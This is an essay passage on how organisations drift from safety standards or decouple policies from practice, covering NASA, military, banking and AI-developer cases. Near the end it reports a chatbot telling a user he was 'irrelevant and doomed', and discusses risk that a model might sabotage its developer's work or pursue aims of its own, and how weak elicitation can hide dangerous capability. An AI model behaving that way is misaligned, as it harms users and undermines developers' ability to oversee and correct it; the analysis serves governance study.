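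The opposing reading is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. A good deal of evidence supports this. Two officials said that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that a flight could go ahead the following week, although the man who signed it denied any connection. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that a failed field joint could mean "loss of human life". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on delays to the repair work with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the unsolved erosion problem, and when the Commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to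 do it."

The words "or should have known" cover two different situations. A manager who approves a launch he believes has a one in ten chance of killing the crew is gambling with their lives. If he has persuaded himself that the chance is too small to matter, when he could have found out that it wasn't, he may be negligent but he isn't gambling. Most of the evidence about Mulloy fits the second description. The official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people in the programme regarded the boosters as among the parts that worried them least. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) gives Vaughan's explanation that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

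Vaughan's account seems strongest for the years up to 1984. By the second half of 1985, some of the engineers closest to the joint no longer regarded the damage as normal. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he admitted that he had not told the right people. For this later period, one also has to explain why the engineers' alarm did not reach people higher up, and pressure of time and money was probably part of the reason. Schedule pressure makes people readier to accept a reassuring calculation, so it can affect a decision without anyone knowingly taking a gamble. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after what Vaughan considered a similar decision process, according to the publisher's description in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Chicago Reference). That similarity counts somewhat against blaming the 1986 accident on a few reckless individuals.

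### The helicopters over Iraq

NASA's standard shifted over a series of minuted meetings, but practice in the field can move away from a written procedure without any meetings.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft were taking part in Operation Provide Comfort, which kept Iraqi forces away from Kurdish settlements. An AWACS, a radar plane with controllers on board, was there to tell pilots which other aircraft were in the area. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

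In his book *Friendly Fire*, the Army officer Scott Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The operation's planners had written detailed rules to keep aircraft apart, but each unit then adapted the rules to its own work.

The rules barred aircraft from entering the no-fly zone until fighters had swept it. The Army's helicopters flew low, made many stops and often changed their plans at short notice. Waiting for the fighters would have made their job very difficult, so they got into the habit of going in first. They also kept the radio frequency and identification code they used outside the zone, although aircraft inside were supposed to switch both. The AWACS controllers had trouble following helicopters that kept landing or disappearing behind mountains,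 and came to treat them as not really their responsibility.

The Air Force planned its own flights in great detail but had little information about the Army's. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the daily tasking order contained no detailed information about the Black Hawk flight, and the controller did not tell the fighter pilots what they needed to know. The pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone that morning. When they found two helicopters and electronically queried them for the code used inside the zone, they did not get the answer a friendly aircraft should have given.

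Each practice made sense to the people who followed it, and on most days it caused no trouble because the helicopters and the fighters had little to do with each other. But each unit assumed that the others were following the written rules. The fighter pilots relied on the rule that nobody would be there before them, long after the Army had stopped observing it. In Snook's terms, the units were loosely coupled most of the time. When they suddenly became tightly coupled, meaning that what one did immediately affected the other, they needed the shared procedure that they had all stopped using.

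A hypothetical example shows why nobody noticed. Suppose that three independent checks keep friendly aircraft from shooting at each other, and that each check fails one time in ten. All three fail together in one encounter in 1,000. If local habits make each check fail half the time, all three fail in one encounter in eight, which makes an encounter 125 times as dangerous. But if fighters and helicopters meet unexpectedly on only one flight in 500, accidents will still be an average of 4,000 flights apart. A unit could rotate its people through several tours without seeing any sign of a problem.

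It was also hard to decide whom to punish. The Pentagon's investigation found mistakes by almost everyone, from the commander of the operation to the pilots. One AWACS officer, Captain Jim Wang, faced a court martial, which acquitted him in June 1995. The penalty in Feaver's theory works best on someone who chose to shirk, but the people in this case had mostly inherited their way of working from their predecessors.

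### JPMorgan's risk limits

A firm can also drift when it has precise limits and measures itself against them every day. The best-documented case is JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office roughly tripled its holdings of credit derivatives in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. These are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The office lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

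The investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. Staff tended to ignore a breach, dispute the measure or ask for a higher limit, and rarely reduced the risk.

One of the limits applied to "value at risk", the daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on no more than one trading day in twenty. The office's limit was $95 million. In January 2012 the office exceeded it, and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way for the office to calculate value at risk. This cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, which was $29 million below its limit, so the traders could buy more.

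The new model contained mistakes. The bank's task force found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the change is about 9.5 per cent of the average but only 4.8 per cent of the sum, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The bank could not say exactly how much this had lowered the total. It withdrew the model in May. In February, another of the bank's risk measures had estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the actual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

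As at NASA, the people who loosened the standard generally had the authority to do so. Dimon could raise the bank's limit, and the reviewers could approve a model. The bank had been developing the new model since 2011 and expected it to be more accurate than the old one, which staff thought exaggerated the risk. The uncorrected breaches are closer to plain deviations from policy, though some were breaches of warning levels rather than binding limits. JPMorgan is a less clear example of drift than the other two, because the investigators found that traders had hidden losses by reporting flattering prices. Those traders were concealing the losses from people who would have objected, rather than following a standard that had loosened.

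### Telling drift from learning

Organisations should sometimes relax their rules. If the cooker firm tests a hundred scorched seals until they burst and finds that every one holds at ten times the pressure it would face in a kitchen, it would be silly to keep scrapping seals with small marks. From outside, this may look much the same as drift, because in both cases the firm used to reject marked seals and now accepts them.

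A run of safe results is weak evidence of safety on its own when the feared event is rare. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a one in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. Even with a risk of one in ten, it would have been about 8 per cent. NASA therefore could not infer from its record that the risk was tolerable. It needed evidence about the joint, and the evidence it had, including the bench tests on cold rubber, suggested that the risk was not tolerable.

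How people respond when a prediction fails is more informative. Thiokol had predicted damage of at most 0.090 inches, but the actual damage was 0.171 inches. Mulloy defended the calculation by saying that it applied only to rings that had sealed. That was not unreasonable, and the change in the air test addressed the fault he had identified. But Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the commission, asked why the surprise at the nozzle had not made NASA doubt its analysis of the field joints as well. Someone learning from a failed prediction would normally become less confident about related predictions, at least for a while.

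The timing and direction of changes are also clues to drift. A bank that replaces a risk model while over its limit, and finds that the new model halves its measured risk, has more to explain than one that makes the same change while within its limit. If ten successive revisions each permit more, the organisation should compare the latest standard with the first one, not just the previous one. The same check would apply to an AI developer that revises its thresholds or shortens its model tests after several uneventful releases. These patterns do not prove drift, since evidence may support every relaxation, but the organisation should then be able to produce the evidence for each one.

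These signs are easier to recognise after an accident, which can mislead researchers. Suppose that 100 organisations relax a safety standard and five of them later have a disaster. Investigators study the five and find a relaxed standard in every one. They may conclude that relaxing standards usually leads to disaster, although it did so in only 5 per cent of cases. Vaughan and Snook both started from a catastrophe, and the Senate's investigators did much the same, so their work can show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

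Knowing the outcome also changes which documents seem important. In 1979 engineers at Marshall wrote a memo calling Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable", which now seems prophetic. But a large engineering programme produces many worried memos, and an investigator who starts with the part that failed will read the ones about that part. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but the commissioners selected those facts after they knew which ones mattered.

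Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing what people at NASA knew at each date. Her book describes the eve of the launch in its first chapter and again in its eighth, after six chapters of background, and the managers' behaviour is much easier to understand the second time. This method can mislead, because almost any decision will seem reasonable when described entirely in the terms of the people who made it.

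Participants have hindsight too. Mulloy told the Commission that the rings had a comfortable margin, because they could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst loss in a field joint had been 0.053. A Commission staff member pointed out that the earlier reviews had relied on a different comparison, 0.090 inches against 0.095. The 0.125 figure came from tests NASA ran after it had already decided to keep flying.

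## Policies announced but not built into the work

NASA began with a strict standard for its O-rings and loosened it over several years. Other policies never affect the work. Leaders announce them, perhaps sincerely, but nobody changes the budgets and targets that determine what people do each day. Sociologists call this separation of adopted policy from daily work "decoupling".

Suppose retailers stop buying pressure cookers from any firm that has no safety review. One firm appoints a head of safety and describes her work in its brochure, which satisfies the retailers. But the warehouse's software still prints a shipping label as soon as a cooker is boxed, and has no field for her approval. The cookers therefore ship on the same schedule as before, and she reviews them only after customers have them.

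### Why a gap can be useful

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them. Personnel departments and safety programmes, for example, bring a company support and protect it from accusations of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

Outsiders' expectations of an organisation are general and often don't fit its work. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. The organisation could refuse to comply or admit that its policy doesn't work, but it would lose support either way. It can avoid this by keeping the policy on paper and letting staff settle the practical problems informally.

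Managers do little close inspection because it would reveal the gap between policy and practice. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. People in the organization assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders often prefer not to look either. Meyer and Rowan don't consider this fraudulent, since people who trust each other may work hard to make an awkward arrangement succeed. They expect less decoupling of policy from practice where outsiders can judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils well.

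Not every gap between policy and practice exists because it helps the organisation. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. It found that when parts of a firm responded to outside pressure without central coordination, decoupling could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. The cooker firm's directors may have intended to fool the retailers, or may have assumed that somebody would update the software.

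Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish between policies that people don't carry out and policies that people carry out but that don't serve their purpose. The cooker firm has the first problem. It would have the second if it changed the software so that nothing shipped without a review, but the review checked only the paint.

Only a failure to carry out a policy can be a deviation from it. For example, an AI developer would deviate if it promised a system card (a report on a model's testing and safeguards) and launched the model without one. If it published a card that told readers nothing useful, it might still have done what it promised.

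### Incentive plans and share buybacks

Most early evidence of decoupling came from case studies of single organisations. James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for it across hundreds of large American companies, first in their use of long-term incentive plans. These plans give a chief executive shares or cash only if the company meets performance goals over several years. Investors liked them because they tied pay to results, but chief executives had less reason to, since the plans made their pay less certain.

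*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) studied 570 companies over two decades and found that many adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but made little or no use of them. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had performed badly. Companies that adopted plans early were more likely to use them. Later adopters may have wanted mainly to look like other companies.

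A second study, Westphal and Zajac's *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), covered 408 companies and compared investors' reactions to real and symbolic plans. It counted a plan as symbolic if the company announced no awards under it. Of 197 plans adopted between 1985 and 1991, 102 (52 per cent) were symbolic. Over two days, share prices rose about 2.1 per cent more than expected after a symbolic plan and 1.9 per cent more after a real one. The gains had not faded a year later.

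Companies usually announced a plan and its first awards in the same document, so an investor could have noticed that there were no awards. The company's explanation seemed to matter more. When a company said that its plan would align the chief executive's interests with the shareholders', a symbolic plan raised the share price by 2.8 per cent over two days, compared with 1.4 per cent without that explanation.

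Symbolic plans also seem to have protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person be both chief executive and chairman of the board. In the statistical model that Westphal and Zajac used, a symbolic plan in the previous three years multiplied the odds that a company would separate the two jobs by

e^(−0.825) ≈ 0.44.

The odds were less than half those of a company with no plan. Real plans reduced them even more, so investors may have treated the two reforms as substitutes without noticing that one was empty.

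In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac then turned to share buybacks, in which a company announces that it will buy a certain number of its own shares, usually to return cash to shareholders. They followed 412 companies and divided the number of shares each one bought in a year by the number it could still buy under its plan. The average was 9 per cent. A company that bought 9 per cent of the remaining shares each year would have bought about 38 per cent of the total after five years (1 − 0.91⁵).

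Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. The measure of power combined how long he had served relative to the directors, the share of directors appointed after him, whether he was also chairman, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back less if they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their plans, or if they had previously left an incentive plan unused. Westphal and Zajac think executives learn from these experiences that they can announce a policy and not follow it.

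However, the effect of power was quite small. When two chief executives differed in power by a typical amount, the share bought each year differed by about 0.4 percentage points. This difference is detectable across hundreds of companies but would not help predict what a particular company will do.

It is also unclear how many buybacks went uncompleted. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual share reacquisitions in open-market repurchase programs*, studied 450 programmes from the 1980s and found that companies bought on average 74 to 82 per cent of the announced shares within three years, much more than the 9 per cent a year would suggest. According to Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, companies did not have to disclose their purchases until 2004, so earlier researchers had to estimate them or rely on companies that volunteered the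 figures.

Disclosure may have led companies to complete more of the buybacks they announced. Simkovic tracked 365 buybacks announced in 2004, after the new disclosure rule took effect. Twenty months after the announcement, companies had completed an average of 80.3 per cent of each programme, compared with 62.6 per cent in earlier research. The earlier figure rests on poorer data, so some of the increase may come from better measurement. But an increase is what one would expect if companies had been relying on nobody checking.

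Few of these companies had broken a rule. A buyback announcement allows a company to buy shares but does not oblige it to, and managers might reasonably stop if the price rises or they need the cash. The studies therefore show that announcements do not reliably predict what companies do, which is a weaker claim than saying that half of all companies deviate from their policies.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

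A policy can also fail because the leaders who set it reward people for breaking it. The American bank Wells Fargo had a code of ethics that forbade employees to open accounts without the customer's consent. Its leaders also wanted each household to have eight of the bank's products, and they set branch sales targets accordingly. Employees who missed their targets could lose their jobs. According to an investigation by the bank's independent directors, published in April 2017, some managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

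Many employees met their targets by opening accounts that nobody had asked for. Regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, when the estimate was 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such conduct over five years.

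The leaders had plenty of warning. According to the directors' report, an internal memo of 2004 found that cases of employees cheating on sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and warned that staff felt they could not reach their goals honestly. In 2015 the chief executive, John Stumpf, wrote to a colleague that only about 1 per cent of employees lost their jobs for gaming the system, and that the problem was not systemic.

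Stumpf had a point, since most employees probably did not open false accounts and the bank did dismiss some who did. But the number of dismissals depended on how hard the bank looked. In its 2020 charges against former executives, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, said that the bank's monitoring had at first picked out only the most suspicious 0.01 per cent of employees, which would be ten people in a workforce of 100,000.

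In terms of the agency condition, the bank's leaders had raised the gain from breaking the rule while keeping the chance of detection low. They wanted more products per household, a figure they reported to investors as a sign of customer loyalty. They probably did not want false accounts, which earned the bank very little. But an account the customer didn't know about raised the figure as much as one he wanted, so the target had also stopped serving its purpose.

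The dismissed employees had deviated from the code, but their successors faced the same targets. In October 2016 the bank abolished sales goals for branch employees. Stumpf resigned that month, and the board later took back tens of millions of dollars in pay from him and from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches.

### The Lavelle affair

Wells Fargo's leaders put their sales targets in writing. When leaders instead undermine a written rule through private remarks, it is much harder to say who departed from the policy.

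President Johnson stopped the regular bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968. American reconnaissance planes continued to fly over the country with armed escorts. The rules of engagement allowed the escorts to carry out what the military called "protective reaction" strikes if the enemy fired at the planes or directed missile or gun radar at them.

In the summer of 1971, General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force, which flew these missions. By then North Vietnam had begun to connect its long-range search radars to its missile sites. A missile crew could follow a plane on the search radar and switch on its own radar only at the last moment, which gave the pilot very little warning. Lavelle reasoned that this network was always operating against his planes, so the condition for attacking was met as soon as they crossed the border.

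Between November 1971 and March 1972, Lavelle's aircraft carried out about 28 raids, totalling some 147 flights, that the Air Force later considered unauthorised. In January a crew reported that it had bombed its target without drawing enemy fire. Lavelle told the officers present that they could not report "no reaction". Staff at an air base in Thailand then began to invent enemy fire in their reports. Lonnie Franks, a sergeant who had to help write them, complained to Senator Harold Hughes, and the Air Force sent its inspector general to investigate.

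General John Ryan, the Air Force Chief of Staff, removed Lavelle from his command. In April the Air Force announced that Lavelle was retiring for personal and health reasons, but the real reason soon became public. Lavelle told Congress that his superiors had encouraged him to interpret the rules generously. His immediate superior, General Creighton Abrams, denied authorising the raids. On 29 June 1972 President Nixon told reporters that the raids had not been authorised and that it was proper to remove Lavelle. The Senate refused to let Lavelle keep even three of his four stars, and he retired as a major general.

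In 2007 *Air Force Magazine* published extracts from Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations, in an article by Aloysius Casey, a retired Air Force general, and his son Patrick. On 3 February 1972 Nixon told his ambassador in Saigon, Ellsworth Bunker, that protective reaction should include "preventive reaction" against missile sites. He wanted Abrams to know this but did not want it made public. In June, shortly before the press conference, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he did not want Lavelle made a scapegoat. In October he said, "we did tell him about protective reaction being very generous".

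Melvin Laird, who had been Secretary of Defense at the time, then wrote to the magazine that he had told Lavelle to interpret the order liberally. An Air Force review board recommended restoring Lavelle's rank, and in 2010 President Obama nominated him for it, 31 years after his death. The Senate Armed Services Committee still had questions about the evidence, and the nomination lapsed.

The recordings make it very hard to believe that Lavelle simply defied his leaders, but they don't settle the case. The raids began almost three months before Nixon spoke to Bunker, so that conversation could not have authorised the early ones. Nixon was talking about missile sites, while Lavelle's targets also included airfields and heavy guns. It is also unclear how much Lavelle knew of what Nixon wanted. Laird's letter is the best evidence that Lavelle received encouragement, but Laird wrote it some 35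 years later, and it describes encouragement to read the rules liberally, not to ignore them.

Lavelle's command may have filed the false reports in 1972 to hide the raids from its leaders, or to deceive Congress and the public rather than the president. Lavelle said he had not meant anyone to invent enemy fire, and no known recording from before the raids shows Nixon asking for it. But during the secret bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, the Air Force had filed false reports as part of a system that Nixon's government approved.

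On the available evidence, Lavelle probably broke the written rules with some encouragement from above and went further than anyone had clearly told him to. Those who blamed him in 1972 had no access to the president's conversations. They relied on the rules and on denials from his superiors, who had an obvious interest in denying responsibility. The strict rule reassured a public that wanted the war to end, while the private remarks gave the leaders some of the bombing they wanted. If the leaders intended this, they had decoupled their own policy from practice, and a subordinate took the blame.

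Anyone who blames a subunit should find out what its leaders told it as well as what they wrote. A leader's private wish does not authorise a subordinate who had not heard of it before acting, even if the subordinate happens to do what the leader wanted. Otherwise, any officer could defend himself by guessing that his superiors secretly approved.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much more capable than people under human control. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, but the same chips can be used to build products and serve customers, so the promise would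 take computing power from those uses only if managers set the chips aside for the team.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power, and that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent.

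The wording makes it hard to prove a breach. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, so that the promise covered 20,000. The company might have meant to give the team all 20,000 for four years, a quarter of the total each year, or most of them in the fourth year. The promise also covered only a share of what OpenAI had already secured, so if the company later had 400,000 chips, the team's 20,000 would be only 5 per cent. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never clearly explained to the team how it would calculate the team's share.

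Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In July 2024 five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise. The company answered that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for a single team. Altman repeated this publicly on 1 August.

The original announcement gives this answer some support. In it, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20 per cent, the promise has become much easier to keep, because a company could meet it by relabelling chips that its safety staff were already using.

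John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took over its alignment research after Leike left, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Leike had already joined Anthropic, and Sutskever had founded his own company. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise. It has apparently not published figures that would let anyone check whether it is doing so.

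The reports are better evidence of decoupling than of deviation. The people who spoke to Fortune may have had grievances, but their account agrees with what Leike said under his own name, and OpenAI's response included no figures that contradicted it. If they are right, the leaders who made the promise, rather than the team, departed from the policy by deciding to use the chips they controlled for something else.

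## From testing to launch at an AI developer

OpenAI had no set date on which to show that it was keeping its promise of computing power. A model release is easier to track because someone has to decide on a particular day whether to launch, and the company's published policies set out what should happen before and after.

OpenAI and Anthropic follow processes that are similar in outline. Staff decide whether the release needs a review. If it does, they test the model, judge whether it has reached a capability threshold, and check the safeguards. The leadership takes advice and decides whether to launch, and the board can examine the decision. The company then publishes a report on the model and watches for changes that would require another review.

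Outsiders mostly learn about the steps between testing and launch when somebody complains, testifies or leaks, so in most known cases something seemed to go wrong.

### Whether a release needs a review

A team that classes its release as minor can skip every later step, so a lot depends on this first decision.

OpenAI's two frameworks use different criteria to determine which models they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework follows legal thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train, and European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds. Its April 2025 version covers every "frontier" model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how customers can use an existing model,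 and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. Someone has to decide what counts as "frontier" or "significant", possibly before anyone has tested the model.

An early dispute over this step concerned Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with computing power and built OpenAI's models into its products. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI, whose procedures dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later use in a product.

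In November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were genuine, but they resembled ones other people received from the new Bing chatbot a few months later. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

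Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the test, and OpenAI did not release it to the public until March 2023. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, citing a New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft's first explanation may have been accurate, since a feature that started on earlier models in 2020 could have moved to GPT-4 two years later, but readers would not have known from it that GPT-4 was involved.

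The test broke the two companies' rule unless they had exempted small trials. Microsoft has confirmed that the review did not happen, but the claim that OpenAI objected rests on the New Yorker's reporting. The reason for the missed review is much less clear. Search engines often test changes on small groups of users, so the Bing team may have followed a familiar routine that did not include the board. It may also have known about the board and not wanted to wait. No published evidence favours either explanation. Either way, the arrangement was unusually weak because OpenAI could not give orders to Microsoft's staff and the two companies had no common superior.

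A dispute about the safety board also arose inside OpenAI. In May 2026 a court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026), she said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's chief lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, tells the same story about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

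Murati's sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but it is one person's account of a private conversation. She gave it in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company. She complained that Altman told different people opposite things, though she had still wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The mismatch with Kwon shows that somebody was wrong about the legal advice, but not whether Altman had misunderstood a lawyer or made the advice up. Nor does it show that the model was released without a review. If he did make the advice up, he was trying to get round his own company's rule, and Murati made that harder by ringing the lawyer.

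OpenAI's governance framework does not mention the joint board. It gives the advisory role to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

### Testing

OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can run quickly and often. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out. If the score is high, staff look at other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model or longer studies by outside testers, because the automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability and can't prove that the model has it. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outsiders for help.

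A model can also score badly because the testers did not get the best out of it. Suppose it solves a task on one attempt in ten. A single attempt will usually fail, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰,

or about 65 per cent. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a minimum, since customers may later find better methods.

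Elicitation takes time, so people inside and outside these companies worry about rushed tests. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported complaints from unnamed employees that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

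OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In the version of the story that the Sun Journal carried, a representative, also unnamed, said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

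The framework set no minimum length for testing, so a week of tests was not a deviation if the team completed them. OpenAI later rated the model "medium", the highest rating it then allowed for release. The fallback plan is good evidence that an alarming result would have changed which model customers received. The date would have stayed the same, since OpenAI would have launched one version or the other. NASA engineers also faced the pressure of a fixed date and had to argue for a delay, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone at OpenAI found a serious problem and was overruled.

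In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a more general version of the complaint, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the process. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. OpenAI also argued that automation had made its tests more efficient.

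Some of the evidence comes from named sources. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, although that included retraining the model as well as testing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in April 2025 that it had examined OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. Both statements fit the claim that testing had become shorter, but they don't show that it had become worse.

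An invented example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each week of testing has an even chance of exposing it. After t weeks, testers will have found it with probability

1 − 0.5ᵗ.

In one week of testing, staff would find the flaw half the time, and in six months they would almost certainly find it. If automation lets them do four weeks' work in one, they would find it in a single week about 94 per cent of the time, so OpenAI's reply is plausible. But automation repeats tests that somebody has already thought of, and people may need to use a model for weeks before they think of new ones. As with GPT-4o, the reports do not show that OpenAI broke a rule. The complaint is that staff had too few days to look for flaws, which would point to normalisation of deviance only if they had also seen warning signs and come to accept them.

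Anthropic's lapses in testing are the best documented, because the company listed them itself in October 2024. Its original policy required new tests every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. Its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a margin of 1.5 (6/4).

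Anthropic found four shortfalls when it reviewed its first year under the policy:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the sample tasks for testing how well a model works on its own without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer.
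- The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic did not know how to predict it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. The delay is the clearest and the least worrying, and the company says it used the extra days to improve the tests. Weak elicitation is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model look harmless, as the example of ten attempts shows. The missing buffer is a different kind of failure, which no amount of supervision would have fixed, because the policy required a measurement that nobody could make. Staff substituted observation and rough predictions.

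After missing a three-month testing deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the interval to six months. It argued, reasonably, that a longer interval would prevent rushed, poorer tests, but the extra three months far exceeded the three-day delay.

### Judging thresholds and safeguards

After testing a model, the developer has to interpret the results. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is cautious because the extra safeguards then apply automatically.

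Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the main risks that the model might pursue aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, because it had promised one when it launched the previous version.

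The report gave readers much of what the threshold would have required. Anthropic's separate promise of a report was more useful to outsiders than another assurance about the threshold would have been, because they can easily check whether the report exists but cannot check a subjective finding that a model falls just short.

OpenAI then judges whether the safeguards are good enough by assessing how much risk remains with them in place, considering both the size of the harm and its probability. Its governance framework covers very large harms, such as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If staff find the remaining risk acceptable, they must write down their reasoning and foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold.

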